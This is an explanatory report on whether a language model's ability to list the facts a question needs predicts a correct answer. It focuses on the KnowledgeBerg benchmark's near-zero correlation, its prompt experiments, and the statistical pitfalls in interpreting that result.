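# Does knowing the relevant facts predict whether a language model answers correctly?

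## Coverage, accuracy and how they can be compared

A large language model learns facts as it is trained to predict text in a very large body of writing. Asked for the capital of France, it will normally answer "Paris" without looking anything up. The fact is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine which words the model produces. Many questions, though, can only be answered by combining several facts, and the model may know all, some or none of them. To test whether knowing those facts predicts a correct answer, researchers need a score for the model's knowledge of the facts, a score for its answer and a way to compare the two.

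### Facts in the weights

Experiments with small models give the clearest evidence that weights alone can hold facts. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sets of up to 49,920 made-up facts. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They drew the facts at random, so a model could not infer one from another. They counted a fact as memorized if the model ranked the right object first when given the subject and relation. Single-layer networks memorized even the largest set completely.

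Closed-book question answering means answering from memory, with no documents or facts supplied. The term comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who compared the model to a student who must memorize everything before the exam. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, they gave Google's T5 model questions from three existing collections without the accompanying documents. Larger versions did better. On a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for a version with 220 million parameters (weights) to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) attributed the remaining difficulty to remembering the details and to answering the question once the model has remembered them.

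### An example and its scores

The National Cancer Institute's *Regions of the Digestive System* lists eight parts of the alimentary tract, the tube that food passes through: mouth, pharynx, esophagus, stomach, small intestine, large intestine, rectum and anus. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes a multiple-choice question about how the number of parts before the stomach compares with the number after it. Three parts come before the stomach and four come after, a difference of one.

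A question's required facts are the facts from which someone can work out the correct answer. Here they are the eight names and their order. Coverage is how much of the required facts a model produces when asked for them, from 0 to 100%.

Suppose a model, when asked for the parts, lists the mouth, esophagus, stomach, liver, small intestine, large intestine and anus. Six of the seven items are right. The liver is an accessory organ and does not belong to the tract, and the pharynx and rectum are missing. Precision is the share of the listed items that are right, 6/7 or about 0.86. Set recall is the share of the true items that appear in the list, 6/8 or 0.75. (Plain "recall", as in recalling a fact, means producing a fact from the model's own memory.) The F1 score combines the two by their harmonic mean:

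F1 = 2 × precision × set recall / (precision + set recall) = 0.80

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and set recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a list needs both to score well. A model that writes only "mouth" has perfect precision and a set recall of 1/8. The ordinary average would be 0.56, but F1 is 0.22. F1 is called Universe F1 when it measures how much of a complete list like this one a model has written out. It ignores order, so a model that names all eight parts in the wrong order still scores 1.

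An instance is one model's attempt at one question, and it is either right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of instances that are right, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes as the mean of item-level scores of 0 and 1.

### Asking for the facts separately

To measure coverage, researchers have to elicit the facts separately from the question that needs them. One way is to ask the model for all the facts at once. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, instead asked models which of two rivers is longer and, in separate prompts, how long each river is. A single correct reply can be luck, so Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, asked about each fact in several wordings and counted it only if the model answered correctly and consistently. Models also state facts in their chain of thought, the reasoning they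 write out before the final answer, and Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined those facts in *Thinking to Recall*.

All of these methods measure what a model produces, which can be less than what its weights hold. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it at the point where the original passage broke off, or could answer a question placed right after that passage. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four free-standing questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played its first concert but fail to say which famous band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not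 recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning. Low coverage is therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent from the weights. It is better evidence that the model will fail to recall the fact when needed, though recall also depends on how the request is worded.

### Missing facts and misused facts

An evaluator cannot tell from accuracy alone why a model got a question wrong. Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot say whether the telephone or flight came first. The model may lack the dates, or it may have both and fail to compare them. More factual training would help if the dates are missing but do little if the comparison fails. Calderon and colleagues further divide the problem of missing facts into facts that never entered the weights and facts that are stored but hard to recall. A developer needs a larger model or more data to fix the former, and changes in later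 training or more reasoning when the model answers to fix the latter.

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) classified 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models by type of error. An error was a knowledge failure if the model recalled a wrong fact, attached a fact to the wrong thing or never invoked the required rule. It was an application failure if the model invoked the relevant knowledge but misapplied it to the case in the question. When the stored fact was itself the answer, knowledge failures made up 69.8% of the errors and application failures 21.1%. When the model had to apply the fact to a case, each made up roughly 40%. These shares are estimates, since another language model, GPT-5.4, read the reasoning and assigned the labels.

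Comparing coverage with accuracy is worthwhile when answering a question takes more than recalling a required fact. The answer to "Which part of the tract comes directly after the stomach?" is itself a required fact, so coverage and accuracy are almost the same measurement. They can differ more on the question about the parts before and after the stomach, because the model still has to count and compare.

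### Four cases

A model may or may not have the required facts, and its answer may be right or wrong, which makes four cases. In the first of the two expected cases, the model lists all eight parts, counts three in the earlier group and four in the later one, and picks the right option. In the second, it omits the pharynx, counts two and four, and wrongly answers that the later group is larger by two.

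In the other two cases, the answer is wrong despite full coverage or correct despite missing facts. A model can list all eight parts but count the stomach among the earlier ones, which gives four against four and the wrong answer that the groups tie. If a model gives the component facts correctly one at a time and still gets the question wrong, the error is a composition failure. A model that omits both the pharynx and the rectum counts two against three and still answers correctly, because the omissions cancel. A blind guess is also correct one time in eight, since the question has eight options.

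The correlation between coverage and accuracy weakens when models have the facts but answer wrongly, or lack the facts but answer correctly. For example, models might have the facts in 50 of 100 attempts. If they answer correctly in 40 of those 50 attempts and in 10 of the other 50, coverage predicts accuracy well. If they answer correctly in 25 attempts from each group, coverage does not predict accuracy at all, even though half of the attempts still fit the expected pattern of right answers with the facts and wrong answers without them.

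### Rank correlation

Coverage is usually a matter of degree, so researchers often use a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings agree. A value of 1 means that the orderings are identical, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that neither tends to rise or fall with the other. Spearman's coefficient, written ρ (rho), is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the values. Kendall's coefficient, written τ (tau), is the number of pairs of items that are in the same order on both measures, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

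Suppose four models have coverage of 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and accuracy of 30, 50, 40 and 60%. The accuracy ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, so only the two middle models have changed places. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

With four models and squared rank differences that sum to 2, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The two rankings put five of the six possible pairs of models in the same order and one pair in the opposite order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The two coefficients are on different scales, and τ is often smaller.

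Single attempts are awkward for both methods, because an answer is only right or wrong and many attempts tie. Here are four attempts at the stomach question, each with a list that contains no wrong items, where the model counts correctly from whatever it has listed:

| Parts the model lists | Coverage (set recall) | Before / after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 100% | 3 / 4 | right |
| All but the pharynx | 88% | 2 / 4 | wrong |
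| All but the pharynx and rectum | 75% | 2 / 3 | right |
| Mouth, esophagus, stomach, small intestine | 50% | 2 / 1 | wrong |

Four pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one. The right answer has the higher coverage in three of them and the lower coverage in one. With the usual corrections for ties, ρ is 0.45 and τ is 0.41. For the 100 attempts above, where the model either has the facts or doesn't, both coefficients are 0.6 in the first version and 0 in the second.

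Binning is cruder but easier to read. The researcher sorts attempts into bands by coverage and calculates the share of right answers in each band. A plot of the bands can show a dip or hump that a single coefficient hides, but wide bands discard information. If the four attempts in the table go into one band above 80% and one below, each band has one right answer out of two and the relation disappears. Four attempts are far too few to draw a conclusion with either method.

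### Single attempts and whole models

An instance-level comparison relates the coverage of each attempt to the correctness of that attempt. A model-level comparison uses one average coverage and one average accuracy for each model, as in the example with four models. The two can give very different results. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) recounts the classic example, a 1950 study by the sociologist William Robinson. Using the 1930 US census, Robinson found that race and illiteracy had a correlation of only 0.203 when he compared individual people, but 0.946 when he compared the country's nine geographic divisions. Inferring the individual relation from the group relation is known as the ecological fallacy. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains that "ecological" here refers to collective units such as regions or institutions.

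It is easy to make the same mistake with language models. Training a model longer may improve both its memory and its reasoning. Average coverage and average accuracy would then rise together across models, even if coverage did not indicate which questions any one model gets right. Averages also don't show which questions a model answers correctly. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that models with similar accuracy can succeed on different items.

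Some researchers compute a pooled correlation, which is a single coefficient over the attempts of several models. Each data point is still one attempt, but the coefficient now mixes differences between questions with differences between models. Decoupling means that coverage and answer accuracy have no clear relation, and it may hold at one level but not the other.

### Kinds of study

The most direct way to test whether coverage predicts accuracy is to measure both on the same large set of questions and correlate them. Some researchers keep only the questions whose facts a model can produce on request, and count how many it still gets wrong. Others start with correct answers and test whether the model could have reached them without the required facts. Researchers have also put the facts into the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to recall them, and measured how much accuracy changes.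 Others study whether the facts a model recalls, in separate prompts or in its chain of thought, are associated with correct final answers.

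## The KnowledgeBerg study

KnowledgeBerg is a collection of test questions that a model can answer by knowing every member of a fixed list, such as the eight parts of the alimentary tract. Zhang and colleagues released it in April 2026 and published the study that July in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It is named after the iceberg because the questions look simple, but most of what a model needs to answer them is hidden. For example, one of the study's prompts mentions a one-line question about which domain is most common among the 88 official constellations. Answering it means going through all 88.

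Zhang and colleagues asked each model to write out the lists and scored its answers for coverage. They separately asked it multiple-choice questions about those lists, so they could compare the two results question by question.

### From lists to questions

The collection starts with 1,183 listing questions. Each asks for a list that appears in full in an authoritative source, such as an official document or an ontology (a formal catalogue of the terms in a field). Zhang and colleagues call such a list a universe and the number of its members the knowledge width.

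They made 4,800 multiple-choice questions from these lists, about four per list. To answer one, a model has to perform a series of operations on the list, such as selecting members, ordering them, counting them or comparing two groups. The number of operations, called the reasoning depth, ranges from two to four or more. Each question has 8 to 10 options, so a blind guess is right 10 to 12.5% of the time.

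The question about the alimentary tract has a depth of two because it requires an ordering and a comparison. If a model leaves out the pharynx, three of the seven wrong options fit its incomplete list: that the later group is larger by two, that the earlier group has only two members, and that the groups have six members together.

Another question is about the vocabulary Indian Railways uses for a switch, the movable section of track that sends a train from one line to another. The list has ten entries, including the stock rail, the tongue rail, the heel block and the bolts. The task is to compare the size of one group, the stock rail and the tongue rail, with that of its complement, the other eight entries. The complement is larger by six.

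For the first example, the model needs to know which parts come before and after the stomach. The second example names both rails, so the model needs only the number of other entries, which depends on the source. Real switches also have slide chairs and stretcher bars, which this list leaves out, so a model that included them would get the question wrong. The boundary of the alimentary tract is clearer, since the National Cancer Institute classifies the salivary glands, liver, gallbladder and pancreas separately as accessory organs.

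The lists cover ten subject areas. Life science, health and food is the largest, with 311 lists and 1,234 questions, about a quarter of the total. The others include geography, sports, transport, law and the calendar. Zhang and colleagues chose the areas and lists by hand, which they acknowledge may have biased the selection. They left out fast-changing topics to keep the answers stable. The median list has 12 members, and very few have thousands. The results therefore provide little evidence about current events or very long lists.

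### Scoring the lists and the answers

In both tasks, the prompts contained no solved examples, and the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

To score a list, Zhang and colleagues split the model's output at commas, semicolons and line breaks, and removed bullets, numbering and duplicates. They then looked for exact matches with the true list, ignoring capitalization, extra spaces and final punctuation. A second language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, judged the remaining items. They instructed it to accept abbreviations, translations, alternative names and small spelling differences, and to reject items that were merely related or that it was unsure about. "Gullet" should therefore count as "esophagus". Each true item can match only once, so a model that writes both words gets credit for one, and the other lowers its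 precision, which lowers its Universe F1.

Zhang and colleagues list the use of a judge as a limitation because its decisions may favor some models over others. The judge belongs to the same Qwen family as four of the eleven models in the main test. The splitting rule can also penalize a model whose list is perfect, because it turns any introductory sentence into one or more wrong items. *ListQA* (2026), a later test of 34 models on listing facts from memory, scores factual content and format separately, which makes it easier to tell formatting errors from errors of recall.

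The multiple-choice questions need no judge, since the model either picks the right option or doesn't. However, the models were limited to 512 tokens for a multiple-choice answer, or somewhat under 400 words of English, compared with 10,240 tokens for a list.

A model that reasons at length could reach the 512-token limit before choosing an option. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model in the study, writes out its reasoning by default. Sample code from its developer, Qwen, allows 81,920 tokens with reasoning on and 32,768 with it off. Zhang and colleagues do not report which mode they used.

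### Scores of eleven open models

The main test covered eleven open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their average Universe F1 ranged from 5.26 to 36.88 out of 100. If the correct list has twelve items, a model that writes twelve and gets four or five right scores about 37. A model that gets only one right still scores above 5.

Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 16.00% to 44.19%. The table gives each model's accuracy in English and its average over the 17 languages in which Zhang and colleagues repeated the test. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

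| Model | Accuracy in English (%) | Average over 17 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.19 | 38.33 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.71 | 36.62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 38.79 | 32.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.35 | 31.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.90 | 30.63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 32.81 | 30.65 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.06 | 28.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.42 | 27.08 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24.38 | 23.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19.88 | 23.32 |
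| Phi-4-mini | 16.00 | 15.91 |

Larger models did better within the Qwen and Gemma families, except that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored slightly below Qwen3.5-27B. Size is a poor predictor of accuracy across families. Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3.5-27B are nearly the same size, but the Qwen model answered more than twice as many questions correctly. Even the smallest Qwen model, with less than a billion parameters, beat Mistral-Small-24B in English. Phi-4-mini scored only a few points above chance.

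Qwen reports that Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but the model scored only 44.19% on KnowledgeBerg. The gap suggests that questions about whole lists are unusually hard for it, though the two tests used different settings.

Incomplete recall remains common in newer and much larger models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tested 32 models on obscure facts for which published sources give conflicting answers, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave all the documented answers for 52.4% of the questions, compared with 19.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. In most of the other cases, each model gave one answer and left out another.

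### Coverage against correctness

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models tend to fail both tasks on the same material, which low scores on both do not show. They compared the answer to each multiple-choice question with the Universe F1 for the list it is based on.

The KnowledgeBerg study first grouped the attempts into bins by Universe F1. Accuracy varied only weakly between bins and did not rise steadily with coverage.

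They then calculated the rank correlations over single attempts. Spearman's coefficient was 0.0023 and Kendall's was 0.0020, both practically zero.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that the coverage score did not predict whether an answer would be right. The models may still have needed the facts, since measurement errors or differences among models and questions can hide a relation. Zhang and colleagues warn that their correlations do not isolate causes, and they then ran experiments in which they changed the prompt.

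### List size, operations and three stages of failure

Zhang and colleagues grouped the questions by the size of the list, from 6–10 members up to more than 50. Accuracy generally fell as the lists grew and was lowest for the longest lists. It also tended to fall as the number of operations rose from two to four or more.

To explain these patterns, they divide the path from knowledge to answer into three stages, at each of which a model can fail:

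- **Completeness:** the model lacks or misstates some of the required facts. In the alimentary tract example, it forgets the pharynx.
- **Awareness:** the model does not recognize which facts it needs. It might know all eight parts but pick an option that looks plausible without going through them.
- **Application:** the model has the relevant facts in view but carries out an operation wrongly, for example by counting the stomach as one of the parts before it.

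Awareness is the least familiar of the three. In their study of Korean models, Kim and colleagues counted a failure to invoke the required rule as a knowledge failure. Zhang and colleagues treat such cases separately, because a model can have a fact in memory and still not use it to answer the question.

KnowledgeBerg links the effect of list size to completeness, since a longer list is harder to recall in full, and the effect of extra operations to application. The first link is plausible, but a longer list also leaves more to count and compare, so some of the decline on longer lists may come from application. The paper also states that its set of operations simplifies real reasoning.

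Their evidence on awareness comes from a measure called the Iceberg Gap, which is high when a question looks simple but needs a long list and many operations:

Iceberg Gap = (S × W × D)^(1/3)

Here S is how simple the question looks, W is the size of the list and D is the number of operations, each expressed as a percentile rank between 0 and 1. S is highest for short, lightly punctuated questions whose wording is predictable to GPT-2, an older language model. Because the formula multiplies the three ranks, one low rank reduces the result more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A question with ranks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets an Iceberg Gap of 0.43, while the ordinary average would be 0.63.

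Accuracy was lower on questions with a larger Iceberg Gap. Zhang and colleagues consider this compatible with failures of awareness, in which a simple-looking question misleads the model about how much it needs to recall. But the gap includes list size and number of operations, and accuracy falls as either increases, so the result is weak evidence for a separate problem of awareness.

The KnowledgeBerg study also applied the measure to other benchmarks. Where list sizes or operations were not available, a language model estimated them. The paper acknowledges that this risks circular reasoning.

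### Supplying the list and asking for reasoning

The prompt experiments test the stages more directly. Zhang and colleagues compared the ordinary multiple-choice prompt with five variants. One variant only added a request for step-by-step reasoning. Two others required the model to list the members it considered relevant before choosing an option, and the last two supplied the complete, correct list. In each of these pairs, one prompt also requested step-by-step reasoning and the other did not. The table shows the average accuracy of the eleven models.

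| List | No request for reasoning (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 34.1 | 2.2 |
| Written by the model first | 33.3 | 34.4 | 1.1 |
| Complete list supplied | 33.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |

Each change helped little on its own. Asking the model to write a list first raised accuracy by 1.4 points, supplying the complete list raised it by 2.0, and asking for reasoning raised it by 2.2. A prompt with both the complete list and a request for reasoning produced an accuracy of 46.8%, compared with the roughly 36.1% expected from adding their separate gains.

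The two changes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The complete list added only 2.0 points without a request for reasoning but 12.7 points with one. The alimentary tract question shows how this could happen. A model given the eight names still has to find the stomach, count the parts on each side and compare the totals. It may gain little from the list if it tries to do this without writing anything down. A model that works step by step from an incomplete list may count the listed parts correctly and still get the wrong totals.

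In the right-hand part of the table, models that wrote their own lists and then reasoned reached 34.4%, almost the same as with reasoning alone. Replacing their lists with the correct ones raised accuracy by 12.4 points. The gain evidently came from having the right facts rather than just a list. Missing or wrong facts therefore kept the models from answering many questions correctly, even though Universe F1 did not help predict which answers would be correct.

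However, supplying the list may do more than fill gaps in the model's memory. It also indicates that the list is relevant, which could prevent some failures of awareness. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. In the alimentary tract example, the second effect is probably small because the question already names the list.

Even when given the complete list and asked to reason, the models got 53.2% of the questions wrong on average. Most of these errors cannot come from missing list members, so the models more likely failed to apply the facts they had. Some errors may involve other knowledge, such as the properties needed to sort the members into groups.

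### Seventeen languages

Zhang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate all the questions into 16 more languages, then repeated the tests. They grouped the 17 languages by how much training text is available in each. The high group has 12 languages, including English, Chinese and Arabic. The middle group is Bengali, Thai and Turkish, and the low group is Swahili and Telugu.

Most models lost a few points in the languages with less text. Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate in every group, falling from 39.07% in the high group to 36.19% in the low group. Phi-4-14B had the largest drop, from 34.53% to 26.46%. Mistral-Small-24B was the least consistent across languages, and its average over all 17 languages was higher than its score in English.

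The list and reasoning also interacted in the other languages. Averaged across languages, writing a list first raised scores by 1.8 points over the ordinary prompt, receiving the complete list by 2.8, reasoning by 3.1, and writing a list and then reasoning by 3.5. But once the models had the complete list, asking them to reason added another 13.6 points, and this gain was at least 10.2 in every language.

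Reasoning helped by 10.5 points more with the complete list than without it, almost the same as the 10.7 points in English. This makes it unlikely that this extra benefit depends on the English wording of the questions. The replication is not fully independent, because it used the same lists, questions and models. Zhang and colleagues also caution that no native speakers thoroughly checked the translations, which may have made some questions ambiguous or changed their difficulty. The study also did not examine whether speakers of different languages organize these lists differently.

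### Retrieval, voting and self-correction

Users rarely have the exact list, so Zhang and colleagues tried four ways to improve the answers without supplying it.

The most effective method was self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times with some randomness and the most common answer is used. With 16 attempts per question, average accuracy rose from 31.9% to 35.2%. All eleven models improved, and Phi-4-mini gained the most, at 4.35 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many errors occur because models carry out the operations inconsistently. If a model counts correctly in most of its attempts, the most common answer can be right even when some attempts are wrong.

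Self-verification, in which the model writes up to 16 candidate answers and a verifier picks one, did almost as well, averaging 34.9%. Self-refinement, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer, did not help. Average accuracy was 32.0% after one round and about 28% after three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a model starts with missing or wrong facts, its criticism can reinforce the error.

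The fourth method was retrieval, in which a search system adds relevant passages to the prompt. The passages came from a small collection of ontologies, official documents and other sources used to build the questions. The best version combined keyword search with a search for similar meanings and raised average accuracy to 34.7%. The largest gain was 3.78 points, again for Phi-4-mini.

The prompts for voting and retrieval also asked the models to think step by step, which by itself had raised accuracy to 34.1% in the earlier experiment. Voting may therefore have added only about one percentage point, and retrieval about half a point. These comparisons are rough because the settings were not identical.

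Retrieval with reasoning was also far less effective than the complete list with reasoning, which had reached 46.8%. One likely reason is that the retrieved passages did not always contain the whole list. The system selected eight passages of up to 800 tokens each, but the prompt had room for only 12,000 characters, or around 3,000 tokens of English, which is less than half the length of eight full passages.

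### One hundred errors by a stronger model

Zhang and colleagues also tested two closed models, whose weights are not public, on the English questions and asked them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-Chat answered 48.39% correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 65.24%. Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 at less than a quarter of the price of Gemini 3 Pro (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you*). Without any list in the prompt, both models scored higher than the open models' average with the complete list and reasoning.

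The researchers then took a random sample of 100 questions that Gemini 3 Flash had answered wrongly, read its responses and assigned each error to one category:

| Type of error | Share of the 100 errors |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 42% |
| Application | 38% |
| Awareness | 17% |
| Artifact, such as an answer in an unusable format | 3% |

Since the model got about 35% of all the questions wrong, completeness errors would occur on roughly 15 of every 100 questions and application errors on 13. The difference is too small to matter in a sample of this size. Missing facts and misused facts were both common causes of error in this sample, even though the model is much stronger than the eleven open ones.

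The categories are less clear-cut than the percentages imply, because a model can forget one member of a list and also miscount the rest, but each error received only one label. The responses also came from prompts without the complete list, so we can't tell from the percentages which errors would remain if the model had all the facts. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues present the analysis as a supplement to the prompt experiments. They read only wrong answers, so we also can't tell from the sample how often Gemini 3 Flash omitted a required fact and still chose the right option.

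## What a near-zero correlation can and cannot show

Having the relevant facts can help a model answer correctly, even though the rank correlation between coverage and correctness was only 0.0023. In the same study's prompt experiments, supplying the complete list raised the models' accuracy by 12.7 points when they reasoned step by step. The two results can both be right because the experiment changed the information in the prompt, while the correlation compares attempts that also differ in many other ways.

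Zhang and colleagues published the two coefficients, a plot and each model's average scores. This report's calculations below use those results and assume that the correlation covers the English questions under the ordinary prompt, which did not ask for reasoning.

### How large the coefficient could be

Spearman's coefficient cannot reach 1 here, because an answer is only right or wrong. It is highest when every right answer comes with better coverage than every wrong one. Rank the attempts by coverage on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the accuracy. In this best case the right answers fill the top share p of the ranks, and their average rank is exactly 1/2 higher than that of the wrong answers. The covariance of rank and correctness is then p(1 − p)/2. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the ranks, 1/√12, and that of correctness, √(p(1 − p)), gives

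maximum ρ = √(3p(1 − p))

At the eleven models' average accuracy of 31.9%, ρ can be at most 0.81. Lucky guesses lower this maximum further. If a model picks one of nine options at random whenever it cannot work out the answer, it must work out about 23% of the questions to reach 31.9% accuracy. Even if coverage perfectly separated those questions from the rest, ρ would be only about 0.59.

A coefficient is easier to judge as a difference in accuracy. Split the attempts into a better-covered half and a worse-covered half, and let g be the difference in accuracy between them. If accuracy is constant within each half,

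ρ ≈ 0.433 × g / √(p(1 − p))

A ten-point gap in accuracy, such as 36.9% against 26.9%, gives a ρ of only 0.09. If accuracy rises steadily from the lowest coverage to the highest, the same gap gives 0.12. A correlation that looks negligible can therefore accompany a difference in accuracy that users would notice.

But 0.0023 is far smaller than that, and corresponds to a gap of a quarter of a percentage point, or roughly 32.0% against 31.8%. A rank correlation can also be near zero because accuracy peaks at middling coverage and falls on both sides. A large peak is unlikely here, since accuracy varied little between the bins in the study's plot. Across the pooled attempts, Universe F1 was practically useless for predicting which answers would be right.

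### Sampling error and repeated lists

Zhang and colleagues report neither the number of attempts used to calculate the correlation nor a confidence interval. With eleven models and 4,800 questions, there were at most 52,800 attempts. If these were all independent, the standard error of ρ would be about 1/√52,800, or 0.004.

The observations are not independent, because each list supplies about four questions and a model's single Universe F1 for the list is paired with each of those answers. All eleven models also answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups. The method adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, and this term grows if the answers tend to be right or wrong together. The standard error does not change if the scores in a group are uncorrelated, while perfect correlation makes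 the whole group count as one observation.

Calculating the clustered error for KnowledgeBerg requires the individual scores, but the extremes are easy to work out without them. The table shows approximate 95% intervals around 0.0023 and the implied gaps between halves.

| What counts as one observation | Number | Interval for ρ | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt | 52,800 | −0.006 to 0.011 | −0.7 to 1.2 |
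| One model's attempts on one list | 13,013 | −0.015 to 0.019 | −1.6 to 2.1 |
| All attempts on one list | 1,183 | −0.055 to 0.059 | −5.9 to 6.4 |

The last row is a worst case, and the truth is probably above it. Even so, the data rule out a strong relation in the pooled attempts, though there could still be a gap of a point or two, and possibly more.

Whether a difference looks real can depend on which unit is resampled. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026) compared two models on a reasoning test in 15 African languages and found a difference of 2.2 points in accuracy. Resampling single examples gave an interval of 0.9 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero. Resampling whole languages first, and then examples within them, gave −3.5 to 8.3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Ogunade considers the second interval the right one because the comparison was meant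 to hold for languages in general, and examples in the same language resemble each other. Claims about what language models in general know face the same problem, since KnowledgeBerg tested only eleven models, most of them from three families.

### Mixing models together

The published coefficient is a pooled correlation, and a relation that holds in every group can vanish or reverse when the groups are combined. This is called Simpson's paradox, and *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that it is more common than researchers usually assume.

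*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether a language model that has learned a task in one African language does better in a second language if it represents the two languages similarly. Within each of the three models tested, it did, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 for the task of finding names in text. Pooling all 396 language pairs across the models gave a correlation of −0.18. The model with the highest average similarity had the lowest average performance, and this difference between models outweighed the pattern within them.

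Pooling can also hide a relation without reversing it, or create one. Ogunade correlated several statistics of a model's internal state with the benefit of passing a question to a larger model. For one statistic, the correlation was −0.009 with all languages pooled but −0.127 within languages. For another, it was 0.296 pooled but only 0.061 within languages. Choosing between them by pooled correlation would favor the second statistic, even though the first has the stronger correlation within languages.

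KnowledgeBerg's average scores show a similar pattern.

| Model | Universe F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 5.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.6 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12.2 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.5 | 29.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 25.2 | 38.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 33.3 | 19.9 |
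| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.9 | 35.9 |

Across all eleven models, ρ is 0.08, but within families, accuracy mostly rises with Universe F1. The only exception is the last pair of Qwen models, so ρ is 0.8 for Qwen and 1 for Gemma. The larger Phi model scores higher than the smaller one on both measures. The seven Qwen and Gemma models together have a ρ of exactly 0 because the Qwen models have lower coverage but mostly higher accuracy.

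This is only suggestive, because larger models in a family tend to be better at both recall and reasoning, and each family has only two to four models.

The same averages suggest that pooling isn't the main reason for the near-zero coefficient. The covariance of coverage and correctness over all attempts is the average covariance within models plus the covariance of the models' averages. To cancel a positive relation within models, the covariance of the averages would have to be clearly negative, as it was for Idris and colleagues' three models. In KnowledgeBerg it is slightly positive, and the two columns of the table have an ordinary correlation of 0.04. If better coverage went with clearly higher accuracy in all eleven models, the pooled coefficient should therefore have reflected much of that relation. This argument is exact for ordinary covariance but approximate for ranks. The relation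 could still be positive in some models and negative in others.

Mixing different questions can also hide a relation between coverage and accuracy, even within one model. Accuracy fell as the lists grew longer. If the models recited some long, famous lists well, such as the chemical elements, their best coverage would often come with the hardest questions, which would lower the correlation. If coverage also fell with length, the correlation would be too high. Zhang and colleagues do not report how coverage varied with list length, so the direction of this effect is unknown.

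### What Universe F1 misses

Universe F1 does not always measure the knowledge a question requires. In the Indian Railways example, a model that knows there are ten entries can subtract the two rails named in the question and correctly answer that the remaining eight outnumber them by six, without knowing what those eight are.

Universe F1 can rank two attempts in the wrong order. Suppose one model lists nine of the ten entries and omits the bolts. Its Universe F1 is 0.95, but it counts seven other entries and picks the wrong option, "larger by exactly 5". A second model lists ten entries, but only the two rails are correct. Its Universe F1 is 0.20, yet it picks the right option.

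The ten entries also include the length of the switch and the angle at its toe, which are measurements rather than parts, so an engineer could know the equipment well and still get a different total. Even the total for the alimentary tract depends on the source. The National Cancer Institute lists the rectum separately, but many anatomy books treat it as the last section of the large intestine. A model that follows those books lists seven parts, three before the stomach and three after. Its Universe F1 is 0.93, but it wrongly answers that the two groups tie.

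Random errors in the score could weaken a correlation but could hardly erase it. They multiply the true correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, which is the share of the score's variance that reflects what it should measure. Universe F1's reliability would have to be as low as about 0.05% to shrink a true ρ of 0.1 to 0.0023, and about 4% to shrink it to 0.019, the upper end of the middle interval in the table. Errors that depend on the question or the model are a greater concern because they can offset the true relation, as in the railway example.

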